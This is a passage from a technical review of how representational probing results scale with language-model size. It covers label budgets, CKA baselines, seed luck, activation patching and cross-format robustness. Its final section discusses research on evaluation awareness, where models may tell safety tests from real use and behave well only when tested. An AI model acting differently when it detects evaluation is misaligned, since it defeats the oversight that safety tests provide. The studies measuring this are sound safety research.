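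A score with a ceiling has the opposite effect near the top of its range, where it makes steady progress look like a plateau. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in seven Qwen2.5 models and measured the error as 1 − AUROC. Each doubling of model size multiplied the error by about 0.86. On their fitted line, AUROC rises by 2.5 points from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters but by only 1.0 point from 32 to 64 billion. The results flatten out when plotted as AUROC but lie close to a straight line when error is plotted against model size with both axes logarithmic.

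The steep part of the AUROC plot at small sizes might look like a threshold, which can be checked by comparing errors by ratio. In TriForm, the share of wrong answers is multiplied by 0.68 per doubling in the first step and by 0.88 in the second. The first step is therefore still steeper on a log scale, by a factor of 3 rather than the 3.9 on the AUROC plot.

### Too few labels

Three labelled examples per concept, as in TriForm, may be enough for a large model but too few for a small one. Wu and Wei provide the best evidence on this because they varied both model size and label budget. They probed 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using ten label budgets from 32 to one million.

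They had to build their own data because, on publicly available safety datasets, probes either scored near the ceiling with 32 labels or ran out of labels before their scores levelled off. Their six datasets contain pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In the truth dataset, for example, one text in a pair says that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the other says he served in the Marine Corps. The test statements use relations that don't appear in the training data, so a probe can't succeed by learning, say, which birthplaces are common.

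The lowest error that a model reaches with plenty of labels follows a power law in its number of parameters $N$, in billions:

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

With $D$ labels, the error lies somewhere between this floor and 0.5, which is chance:

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

The fraction at the end is the probe's remaining distance to the floor, as a share of the full distance from chance to the floor. It shrinks as the number of labels grows, and faster in larger models.

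For Qwen2.5 on truth, with a probe that reads every layer and every token, the fit gives $A$ = 0.15, $\alpha$ = 0.22 and $B$ = 3,400. For the 0.5B model with 1,000 labels, the floor is 0.15 × 0.5^(−0.22), or 0.175. $D\sqrt{N}$ is 707, so the remaining share is 3,400/4,107, or 0.83. The predicted error is 0.175 + 0.325 × 0.83, or 0.44. The same calculation for all seven sizes gives this table.

| Model size | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
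|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 1.5B | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 3B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 7B | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 14B | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 32B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 72B | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Smallest minus largest | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The predicted gap between the smallest and largest model is more than twice as wide with 1,000 labels as with a million. With 32 labels it almost disappears, because every model is near chance. Giving every model the same, moderately small number of labels therefore exaggerates the advantage of larger models. The predictions come from a formula that differs from the measurements by 0.03 on average and by 0.115 at most. It overestimates the error of the 72B model with 1,000 labels, which was measured at below 0.15.

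The measurement can exaggerate a gap, but the formula doesn't produce a jump. In the formula, the share of the distance covered follows a very gentle S-shaped curve in the logarithm of $N$. Going from 10% to 90% takes nearly 13 doublings of $N$, and no single doubling adds more than about 9% of the distance. TriForm's accuracy could rise at most 94 points above chance, so a doubling could add at most about 8 points, whereas accuracy rose 22 points per doubling in the first step.

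Individual models depart from the smooth formula in the range at issue, though. Wu and Wei also trained a simpler probe, a logistic regression on the last token at one layer, which is much closer to TriForm's. They estimated that covering half the distance from chance to the floor takes this probe 395 labels for the 1.5B model, 127 for the 3B model and 99 for the 7B model. On the probe's fitted curve, 54 labels would cover 23% of the distance at 1.5B, 37% at 3B and 41% at 7B. The increase is 14 points over one doubling of model size, then 4 points over the next 1.3 doublings.

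This looks a lot like TriForm's pattern, but within a single model family and on a task where the errors with a million labels lie within 0.012 of a straight line. So having few labels can by itself produce a step between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Of the five mechanisms in this section, it is the most likely to have enlarged the gap between GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-3B. That gap narrows inside the ten-dimensional subspace, which also supports this explanation, although the subspace accuracies were not measured on held-out data. The size of the effect in TriForm is unknown, because a probe with 18 classes and three examples per class may not follow a curve fitted to yes-or-no questions.

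In Qwen2.5, the last-token probe's half-way point falls from 1,788 labels at 0.5B to 15 at 72B, even though the hidden state widens from 896 to 8,192 dimensions. The extra width gives the probe more weights to set, which on its own should increase the number of labels it needs. Evidently, the property becomes so much easier to find in the larger models that this outweighs the effect of the added dimensions.

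The rate at which error falls with size also differs between families. With the all-layer probe on truth, each doubling multiplies the error by these factors:

| Family | Sizes probed | Error per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B to 9B | × 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 | E2B to 31B | × 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B to 72B | × 0.86 |
| OLMo 3 | 7B and 32B | × 0.89 |
| Ministral 3 | 3B to 14B | × 0.93 |

Error also differs between model families of similar size. Wu and Wei probed three models of Qwen1.5, a predecessor of Qwen2.5, and their errors were higher than those of every other family at a similar size. In OLMo 3 7B, the last-token probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of training, with no change in size. A plot that moves from an old family to a new one can therefore show a drop in error that isn't caused by parameter count.

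None of these probes tests transfer across formats. Wu and Wei hold out relations, pieces of content or pairs of requests from the training data, but the same templates, wrappers and encodings can appear in both the training and test sets. Their jailbreak dataset could be used for such a test, since about a fifth of its requests appear in an encoding such as leetspeak or rot13. Training a probe only on the plain requests and testing it on the encoded ones would show whether the smooth laws also hold across formats.

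### Width and the search for a layer

CKA's chance baseline rises with width, and Gröger and colleagues show that it is of order $d/n$, where $d$ is the width and $n$ the number of items. The reason is that two sets of random vectors always line up a little by accident, and every extra dimension adds another chance to do so. For pure noise with equal variance in every direction, the expected sizes of the numerator and denominator give a baseline of roughly

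$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

which is close to $d/n$ when $d$ is much smaller than $n$.

TriForm is at the other extreme, with 54 texts per format. GPT-2 XL has a width of 1,600, and Qwen2.5-3B has a width of 2,048, according to Wu and Wei. Pure noise would score about 0.97 at either width. Real hidden states vary mainly along far fewer directions, which is how the observed scores can be lower, between 0.73 and 0.87. Two models of the same width can therefore have different baselines if their variation is spread over different numbers of directions. This makes width a poor guide to the baseline, and the only safe course is to measure it for each model.

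The number of layers adds a second bias when a study reports only the best layer. Even among scores that vary only by chance, the highest of many exceeds the average. Gröger and colleagues bound the expected maximum over $M$ comparisons by

$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\max}] \le \mu + C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ bounds how widely the scores scatter and $C$ is a constant. When they compared two artificial models made of independent noise, the highest CKA was systematically larger with 128 layers than with two.

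Their remedy, null calibration, corrects for both biases. The researcher ranks the real score together with those from 200 random pairings of the items. At the usual 5% level, the 191st of the 201 values becomes the threshold $\tau$, and the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

If the study reports the best layer's score, the researcher applies each shuffle of the items to every layer and records the highest score across layers. The threshold based on these scores then accounts for the choice of the best layer.

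CKA between English, Chinese and French is 0.751 in GPT-2 XL and 0.812 in Qwen2.5-3B, but calibration could erase this gain. If $\tau$ were 0.60 for GPT-2 XL and 0.70 for Qwen2.5-3B (invented values), the calibrated scores would be 0.38 and 0.37. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped items require restricted shuffles, so a researcher calibrating scores on TriForm should move the three instances of each concept together.

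Gröger and colleagues applied the method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the 2024 proposal that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on the same representation of the world as they grow. They compared language models from three families with vision models from five, 204 pairs in all, on 1,024 captioned images. The raw CKA scores correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size.

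The mutual nearest neighbours measure counts how many of an item's ten closest items are the same in both models. Its chance baseline is 10/1,023, or about 1%, at any width. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. So larger models were increasingly similar in which items are close to each other, but not in how far apart the items are.

The width bias does not affect a probe tested on a held-out format. If the two formats share nothing, the probe's expected accuracy on balanced test classes stays at chance at any width. Extra dimensions make it easier to fit the training texts by accident, but such a fit does not carry over to another format. Concept RSA also avoids the bias, because its predicted table is fixed and shuffling the labels gives an average correlation of zero at any width. The width bias therefore affects TriForm's CKA scores but not the probing accuracies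 behind the claim of a jump.

Searching for the best layer, however, inflates probing accuracy if the researcher picks the layer by its test score. This bias would make the jump look smaller, since the smaller models have more layers to choose from (48 in GPT-2 XL, 36 in Qwen2.5-3B and 28 in Qwen2.5-7B). The expected maximum of 48 independent normal values is about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and that of 36 values about 2.1. With the earlier range of 3.0 to 8.6 points for the standard error of a model's average, the search would inflate GPT-2 XL's accuracy by less than a point more than Qwen2.5-3B's. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the difference further. Wu and Wei avoid the problem almost entirely with their last-token probe by trying the same five relative depths in nearly every model.

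### Luck in training

Most scaling plots show one trained model per size, but Zhao and colleagues trained 250 small models on a counting task or 200 on an addition task for every width and depth. The models for each task and size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Both tasks require going beyond the training examples. In the counting task, a model learns to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers and must then count through 60. In the addition task, it learns to add numbers of up to 35 digits and must then add numbers of 40.

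At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models succeeding most of the time and others failing almost completely. The average accuracy is then

$$\bar{A}(N) = \pi(N)\,\mu_{\text{success}}(N) + \big(1-\pi(N)\big)\,\mu_{\text{failure}}(N)$$

where $\pi(N)$ is the probability that a run succeeds and each $\mu$ is the average within a cluster. In the addition task, $\pi$ and the average rose fairly smoothly with size. The most common result jumped, because at some size the successful cluster became the larger one. A researcher with a single run per size will usually see something close to the most common result.

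Suppose that each training run either succeeds and scores 80% or fails and scores 20%, regardless of model size, and that the probability of success is 20, 40, 60 and 80% at four successive sizes. The average score over many runs rises by 12 points at each step. But a researcher who trains one model per size has a 54% chance of seeing a single 60-point jump and no other change. The score falls at some step in about 39% of cases and never changes in the other 8%.

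Exact-match scoring did not create the clusters. Zhao and colleagues also scored each addition model by the largest token loss in each answer, averaged over answers. This score is continuous, but the models still often fell into two groups.

Something similar happened with real language models. Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, then trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, using 20 different seeds. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored near zero. At 10%, some answered in the required format and others did not. Above 20%, all of them scored higher than the 25% expected from guessing. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B scored above that level with every seed at 10%. Increasing the share of MMLU data and increasing the model size both moved runs from the failing cluster to the successful one.

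Probes on hidden states have so far given more consistent results. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine additional versions of each of five Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten seeds per size. They trained probes for seven properties, including parts of speech, names and sentiment. Across seeds, the hidden states remained similar and the probes' scores changed in much the same way during training. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both 410-million-parameter models whose training loss had spiked.

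The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Parts of speech and names occur constantly in training text, so training strongly favors representing them in every run. A model trained to count to 30, however, can fit its training data without learning the rule it needs to count to 60. Even in PolyPythias, where averages were stable, individual answers varied. Two models of the same size answered similar shares of benchmark questions correctly but agreed only moderately on individual questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

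A representation shared between English and Python could resemble either case. Most runs will probably learn one if the training text often places the two side by side, as programming tutorials do. If nothing in the data requires it, some runs may keep the formats separate and still predict text equally well. Neither study tested transfer between formats, and the largest PolyPythias model has far fewer than 1.6 billion parameters.

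The PolyPythias models could help test the jump in Ravulapalli and Chadha's binding probe results between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They include nine more public training runs at 410 million parameters. If the probe worked in a few of them, the jump would partly reflect luck. If it failed in all ten runs, including the original, a success rate above about 26% at that size would be unlikely at the usual 5% level. The test would still lack extra runs at 1 billion parameters.

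GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-3B each have only one public run, so seed variation could enlarge or shrink the gap between them.

### Too few sizes

The difference between two neighbouring model sizes can be misleading, as Wu and Wei's results for seven Qwen2.5 models show. They fitted the power law to every set of consecutive sizes, using the all-layer probe on truth with a million labels.

| Adjacent sizes in the fit | Number of fits | Exponent $\alpha$ | Change in error per doubling |
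|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | −0.08 to 0.57 | +6% to −33% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.10 to 0.28 | −7% to −18% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.17 to 0.25 | −11% to −16% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.17 to 0.24 | −11% to −15% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.20 to 0.21 | −13% |
| 7 | 1 | 0.22 | −14% |

Across all seven sizes, the error falls by 14% each time model size doubles, and no model is more than 0.012 from the fitted line. But the error falls more than twice as fast between one pair of adjacent sizes, and it rises between another. All seven models come from one family and were tested on 36,000 examples, so neither a change of developer nor a small test set explains these differences. Wu and Wei conclude that the fitted exponent becomes stable once the largest model in the fit has about ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

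TriForm's two Qwen models differ in size by a factor of only 2.3. Wrong answers on the benchmark fall by 32% per doubling in the first step and 12% in the second, and both rates are within the range found between neighbouring models in Wu and Wei's data. The comparison is rough because Wu and Wei's error is a different quantity from TriForm's share of wrong answers, but it shows that a steep step followed by a shallow one can occur along a trend that is smooth overall. A sudden change can also look like a steady rise if the model sizes are far apart, as could happen between Gemma 3's 1B and 4B models.

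### When averaging hides a threshold

A smooth curve can also hide abrupt changes, because averaging blurs changes that occur at different model sizes. Suppose each of TriForm's 18 concepts becomes transferable all at once, at its own model size, and these sizes are spread evenly over six doublings. Three concepts would become transferable with each doubling, so the average would rise in an almost straight line that shows none of the individual thresholds.

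Averaging over formats can hide a change in the same way. In TriForm, five of the 15 pairs involve Python. A sudden gain of 45 points in each of them would raise the average by 15 points, which would be easy to see. The same gain in a single pair, such as Python and Chinese, would add only 3 points, no more than the lowest estimate of the standard error for a model's average.

Averaging over seeds removes the false jumps that single runs produce, but it can remove real ones too. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, no one-layer model succeeded at any width. Successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity for learning the task. The full spread of results showed this change before most runs succeeded. The average can even fall while successful runs keep improving. This happened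 over part of the range of widths in the counting task, because fewer runs succeeded as the models got wider.

The four larger models in TriForm have similar average accuracies, but there could still be large, sudden changes in a few concepts or pairs.

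## Does higher probing accuracy mean that the model works differently?

A probe can become more accurate while the model keeps working in the same way. The 20-point gap in probing accuracy between GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-3B therefore would not establish the qualitative shift that Yuan and Su suggest, even if size alone caused the gap. In the earlier toy example, the first coordinate of a hidden state encodes "yes" or "no" and the second encodes the format. Suppose a small model puts "yes" at 1 and "no" at −1 on the first coordinate, with a random spread of 2. A probe that reads the sign is right 69% of the time in either format. If a larger model puts them at 2 and −2 with the same spread, the probe is right 84% of the time. Both models use the same shared code, but the signal is stronger in the larger one.

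The larger model would work differently if it used a single direction to encode content in formats A and B, while the small model used a separate direction for each. To show this, researchers would have to find a shared code in the larger model that the smaller one lacks or does not use. Inserting content from one format through that code should change the larger model's output in another format to match. Its behaviour should also change, so that if it can solve a problem in one format, it is much more likely to be able to solve it in another. These changes should appear at the same increase in model size as the rise in probing accuracy, because otherwise the probe may be measuring something else.

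### How patching tests a shared code

Yuan and Su used two kinds of activation patching on all five models. Full patching replaces the last token's hidden state in the target format, $h_{\text{tgt}}$, with the one for the same content in the source format, $h_{\text{src}}$. Subspace patching replaces only the part that lies in the ten-dimensional concept subspace:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{tgt}} + B^{\top}B\,(h_{\text{src}} - h_{\text{tgt}})$$

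The ten rows of $B$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying the difference by $B$ gives its ten coordinates in the subspace, and multiplying those by $B^{\top}$ turns them back into a full-length vector. The patched state therefore has the source's values along these ten directions and the target's everywhere else. The score for both is again the share of the ten most likely next tokens that stay the same.

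The toy example shows why a high score is ambiguous. Let $B$ pick out the first coordinate. Patching "yes" in format A, at (1, 1), into "yes" in format B, at (1, −1), replaces a 1 with a 1, so the output can't change, whether or not the later layers use that coordinate. Patching in "no" from format A, at (−1, 1), is more informative because it moves the state to (−1, −1), the position of "no" in format B. If the model then produces the output for "no", it must be using the coordinate. But Yuan and Su always patch in the same concept, so a perfectly shared code and an unused direction would both score 1.

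In the paper's own control, replacing ten random directions preserves about 99% of the top tokens. On average, ten random directions contain $10/d$ of the squared length of the difference between two hidden states of width $d$. That is 0.6% in GPT-2 XL and 0.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, so the patch hardly moves the hidden state. High top-token overlap alone therefore doesn't show that a patch transferred any content.

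### Does patching change at the same step?

The overlap scores in the table's second column are averages over layers, while the other scores appear to come from one selected layer per model.

| Model | Full patch, English → notation | Concept subspace | Printed 95% interval for the subspace | Ten highest-variance directions | Full patch, selected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.708 | 0.904 | 0.82–0.89 | 0.645 | 0.474 |
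| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.684 | 0.922 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.595 | 0.436 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.654 | 0.943 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.632 | 0.478 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.726 | 0.955 | 0.91–0.94 | 0.740 | 0.557 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.677 | 0.941 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.641 | 0.465 |

Subspace patching shows no jump where probing accuracy does. Subspace overlap rises by 0.018 from GPT-2 XL to Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.021 from Qwen2.5-3B to Qwen2.5-7B, or by 0.020 and 0.017 per doubling of parameter count. The excess $J$ over the Qwen trend is about 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, compared with 14.9 points for probing accuracy.

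The subspace scores are 0.014 to 0.043 above the top of their printed intervals. The resampling code in the paper's appendix would put an average near the middle of its interval, so the scores and intervals probably describe different quantities, such as the score at one layer and an average over several layers. The scores may also cover only one of the four format pairs. Mistral-7B's 0.955 and 0.557 reappear in an appendix as averages for English-to-notation patching alone, which is the easiest pair. If the other models' scores also come from that pair, the table gives no information about subspace patching into code or Chinese.

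Full patching from English to notation does not improve with size either. GPT-2 XL has the second-highest score of the five models. Patching from English to code preserves far fewer tokens, between 16 and 22%. Yuan and Su attribute this to a difference between declarative formats, which state a fact or an inference, and procedural formats, which give steps to carry out. The notation score is 3.2 times the code score in both GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-3B, so the gap is about as large on either side of the proposed shift.

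That gap may have a simpler explanation. After the last layer, the last token's hidden state alone determines the next-token prediction, so fully patching it makes the model produce the source text's output. The score is then the overlap between the outputs of two unpatched runs. An English sentence and a formula may have similar likely continuations, such as a new line, while a Python function may not. After a patch in an early layer, the model can use the earlier tokens, which still belong to the target text, to partly rebuild the state that the patch replaced. This would fit Yuan and Su's finding that overlap falls from early to late layers. They don't report the overlap between unpatched runs, which would show how much of the gap this explains.

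Patching the ten concept directions preserves 90 to 96% of the top tokens, while patching the ten highest-variance directions preserves 60 to 74%. Yuan and Su argue that the concept directions carry information compatible with both formats, while the high-variance directions mainly carry format. That is plausible, but the averages that define the concept directions include the patched texts. The source and target states will therefore tend to have similar coordinates along those directions, which makes the patch small.

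### Removing the subspace

The ablation test removes a set of directions from the hidden state:

$$h_{\text{abl}} = (I - B^{\top}B)\,h$$

Yuan and Su measure the effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the model's next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. For comparison, they remove five directions that separate the formats.

| Model | KL without concept directions | KL without format directions | Ratio, format to concept |
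|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.430 | 0.704 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.125 | 1.951 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.144 | 2.017 | 14 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.054 | 0.886 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.063 | 1.315 | 21 |

Yuan and Su use the ablation results to argue that the concept directions matter to the output, so the high patching scores can't just mean that the model doesn't use them. If the larger models had started to depend on a new shared code, removing these directions should affect them more. But the effect is largest in the smallest model, GPT-2 XL, at more than three times the Qwen2.5-3B value.

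The last column does change abruptly at the same step as probing accuracy. One possible reason is that GPT-2 XL's concept directions carry more format information. Inside the subspace, format RSA is 0.118 in GPT-2 XL, 0.056 in Qwen2.5-3B and at most 0.015 in the other three models. Removing the concept directions from GPT-2 XL therefore also removes some format information. This could reflect a real difference in how cleanly the models separate content from format, or it could reflect a difference between model families, because GPT-2 XL is the only model from its family.

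The ablation method may contribute too, because it sets the ten coordinates to zero, which may be far from their usual values. Suppose a coordinate is 9 for one concept and 11 for another. The average is 10, so 0 is ten times as far from it as either concept's value is. Setting the coordinate to 0 could therefore change the output a lot even if the model doesn't use the difference between the two concepts. Setting each coordinate to its average value would avoid this. A control that removes random directions would also help, but Yuan and Su report one only for patching.

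### Is the code new in the larger models?

Yuan and Su also compare how the models arrange the 18 concepts within their subspaces by correlating the distances between concept averages in one model with those in another. The correlation is 0.79 between GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-3B, and 0.93 between the two Qwen models. GPT-2 XL's correlations with the other four models range from 0.77 to 0.82, slightly below the 0.82 to 0.89 for the remaining pairs from different developers. GPT-2 XL already arranges the concepts in much the same way as the larger models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a new way of representing them appears above 1.6 billion parameters. But similar wording or topics could also bring the same concepts together in every model.

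A second comparison uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for combinations of coordinates that vary together in two models. The average correlation is 0.81 between GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-3B, but some overlap is built in because each subspace keeps ten of the 17 dimensions along which the concept averages can differ. Even if two models sorted the texts perfectly by concept but arranged the concepts in unrelated ways, the squared correlations would average 10/17, or 0.59, and the average correlation would be between 0.59 and 0.77. The distance comparison has no built-in overlap, so it is the better evidence.

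### One problem in fifteen formats

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier* that representations of different formats stay far apart even in Qwen3-32B, which is ten times the size of Qwen2.5-3B. They generated logic circuits with 12 to 16 gates and asked how many outputs would change if one input flipped. They wrote each problem in 15 formats, including English, Boolean expressions, Lisp and a matrix of connections, then averaged the hidden states over all tokens in each text.

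To measure how separate the formats are, they used the silhouette score. For each text, let $a$ be its average distance to other texts in the same format and $b$ its average distance to those in the nearest other format. The score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters. The average score across texts was 0.944 at layer 0, 0.943 at layer 32 and 0.931 at layer 64, the last layer. Format accounted for 97.8%, 95.0% and 96.8% of the variance at those layers. At the other two layers sampled, 16 and 48, the average score was at least 0.82 and format accounted for at least 82% of the variance. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model never merges the formats and has no format-independent representation of a logic circuit.

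The first conclusion fits the data, but the second does not follow. If the two formats in the toy example are at 5.5 and −5.5 on the second coordinate, and "yes" and "no" stay at 1 and −1 on the first, format accounts for 96.8% of the variance, the same share as in Qwen3-32B's last layer, and the silhouette score is 0.91. A probe still transfers perfectly between the formats, so tight clusters do not rule out a shared code.

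In the toy example, format RSA is 0.89 and content RSA is 0.45, even though transfer is perfect. In TriForm, format RSA reaches 67% of its possible maximum in GPT-2 XL and 76 to 82% in the other models, so most of the distance between texts comes from format there too. Yuan and Su call this the form-dominance paradox, and they explain it by arguing that concepts occupy only a few directions out of thousands. This explains how transfer can succeed even when format accounts for most of the distance, but it does not establish that Qwen3-32B has a shared code for circuits. Establishing that would require training a probe on one of the 15 formats and testing it on another.

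The clustering also reflects how Yang and colleagues built the test. At layer 0 the model has not yet processed the text, so the clusters there come from the tokens themselves. Averaging over all tokens gives a lot of weight to wording repeated in every problem of a given format. In the published examples, this includes an opening line that names the format. The circuits are also much alike, so the hidden states reflect few differences in content. Using only the last token would reduce the effect of repeated wording, but the formats would still separate if their endings differed.

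Qwen3-32B's answers also depended heavily on format. It answered 100% of the problems correctly as Boolean expressions, 89% in English and 12.5% in a format that traces signal values. Some formats are harder to work through, so that range doesn't measure shared representations alone. The trace format may even omit the wiring needed to answer. In a parallel test with OpenAI's GPT-5-chat, every trace prompt had exactly 392 tokens, while prompt length in every other format varied from circuit to circuit.

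### One rule in two vocabularies

There is also evidence of codes that don't depend on particular words. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used patterns such as ABBA, which becomes "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in another. The vocabularies share no words, so a probe can't succeed by matching them. Changing the vocabulary is a milder test than changing the format, because the layout stays the same.

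Each prompt contains two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of six patterns a prompt follows, using one vocabulary for training and the other for testing. Its input was what a layer adds to the hidden state,

$$\Delta_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$$

which focuses the probe on that layer's own contribution. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, where the last visible word became harder to read. They report this pattern in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, in Llama-3.1-8B and in Gemma3-12B.

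The strength of this evidence depends on the accuracies, which Zhang and colleagues plot as curves. Guessing among six patterns gives 17%, but accuracy has to exceed 50% to show that the model has carried over the rule from the complete examples. This is because AABA and AABB both begin with AAB, and the other four patterns also form pairs with the same first three symbols. A probe that uses only the unfinished example can therefore narrow the choice to two and score 50%.

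They also removed attention heads, which move information between tokens, from Gemma3-12B. Removing the heads that most combine information reduced accuracy on grade-school maths problems more than removing random ones. But this does not test whether the model uses the pattern code that the probe detects. A direct test would be to replace the ABBA code in a prompt ending in "oil pig pig" with the ABBB code from a "cat dog" prompt, and check whether the model's next word changes from "oil" to "pig".

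The vocabulary results make it likely that models with at least 4 billion parameters have some abstract codes, and the clustering result does not contradict this. Neither result can show at what size these codes first appear, because Zhang and colleagues tested no model below 4 billion parameters and Yang and colleagues examined the hidden states of only one model.

### Does behaviour become less dependent on format?

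Yuan and Su did not test whether their models could solve the same problem in different formats. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, did test this, using question layouts instead of languages or code. They converted multiple-choice questions into true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions, with three wordings of each. A model solves a format if it answers at least two of the three wordings correctly. Their measure of cross-format robustness is

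$$\text{robustness} = \frac{\text{share of questions solved in all four formats}}{\text{share solved in at least one}}$$

They tested two model families, Llama 3.1 and GLM4 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, before and after further training (tuning) on all four formats.

| Model | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 76.7% | 12.1% | 0.1575 |
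| GLM4-9B, tuned | 92.2% | 19.6% | 0.2126 |
| GLM4-32B | 89.9% | 26.0% | 0.2890 |
| GLM4-32B, tuned | 93.3% | 31.1% | 0.3333 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1% | 6.7% | 0.0996 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 90.1% | 13.4% | 0.1492 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.0% | 15.3% | 0.2073 |

In both families, the larger model is more robust before tuning than the smaller one is afterwards. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models depend less on format to begin with. But even the tuned 32B model solves only a third of its solvable questions in all four formats, so its behaviour still depends heavily on format.

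The robustness score also rises when a model knows more. Suppose a model gives the right answer in every format to the questions it knows and guesses on the rest. If the multiple-choice questions have four options, it guesses the true/false version correctly half the time and the multiple-choice version 16% of the time, so it solves 58% of the questions it doesn't know in at least one format. Its robustness is 0.19 if it knows 12% of all questions and 0.38 if it knows 26%. The score doubles even though the model applies its knowledge equally well in every format in both cases. The untuned GLM4 models solve 12% and 26% of questions in all four formats, and their robustness differs by a factor of 1.8, so greater knowledge could explain most of the difference.

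With only two model sizes per family, we can't tell whether robustness rises gradually or abruptly. Robustness rises by 0.072 per doubling of parameter count in GLM4 and by 0.034 in Llama, but the rise between the two sizes could be smooth or sudden in either family. Both comparisons also start well above 3 billion parameters, so they can't test the proposed shift.

The tuning results show that a model's behaviour across formats can change a lot without a change in its size. Tuning GLM4-9B on four formats raised its robustness by 35%. Tuning it only on multiple-choice questions improved its accuracy on those questions but slightly lowered its robustness, to 0.1482. The formats in the training data can therefore matter more than the amount of extra training. Liu and colleagues did not examine hidden states, so it is unclear whether tuning created a shared code or taught the model to use an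 existing one better.

### Do probes and behaviour jump together?

*Probing Representational Emergence in Large Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis at Kennesaw State University, compares probing results with behaviour across 37 model checkpoints of different sizes from eight families, using 27 subjects from the MMLU exam. For each family and subject, a detector classified the change in exam accuracy with scale as a strong jump, a weak jump or a smooth rise. Linear probes measured how much task-relevant information each layer contained.

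Changes in probe results matched changes in behaviour most clearly where accuracy jumped sharply. There, the information first became readable at an earlier relative depth and the layers where it was easiest to read moved deeper, so it was available across more of the network. Where accuracy rose smoothly, probes still found a signal, but it was local or in shallow layers and did not spread through the late ones. The thesis describes the relationship as graded and different from family to family.

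This makes it more plausible that an abrupt change in probing accuracy can accompany a real change in behaviour. But the 27 subjects are a selected set, and comparing neighbouring model sizes can't show which change comes first or whether one causes the other. MMLU is also an awkward test because Zhao and colleagues describe evidence that the jump in its scores comes from learning to answer in the required format. Both the probes and the exam scores could reflect that skill. The thesis does not test transfer between formats, so the jumps it finds may involve information that probes can read only in the exam's own format.

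## How should models of different sizes be compared?

Researchers use probes to test whether a language model can tell a test from ordinary use. A model that can tell the difference might behave well in safety tests and differently afterwards. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that the signal these probes detect grows with model size. Two later studies found that such probes respond strongly to the format and wording of prompts, and one of them found both rising and falling trends with size in the same four models. A study of cross-format representations could have the same problems.

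For each model, Chaudhary and colleagues took about 200 prompts, some suggesting a test and some suggesting ordinary use. They subtracted one group's average hidden state from the other's to get a direction. They then scored 400 texts from a different dataset along that direction and recorded how far the AUROC at the best layer was from 0.5. This distance rose with size across 15 models ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They excluded Qwen models from the main analysis because their scores did not follow the trend, and suspected that those models had seen test data during training. The paper names only ten models outside the Qwen family, so it is unclear which 15 the trend covers.

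### A test, or something that looks like one?

Unlike ordinary requests, benchmark questions usually have a rigid layout, such as a question with four lettered answers. A probe trained to tell the two apart could therefore learn the layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) checked this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by rewriting ordinary requests as benchmark questions. The table gives the share of each group that a probe classified as tests.

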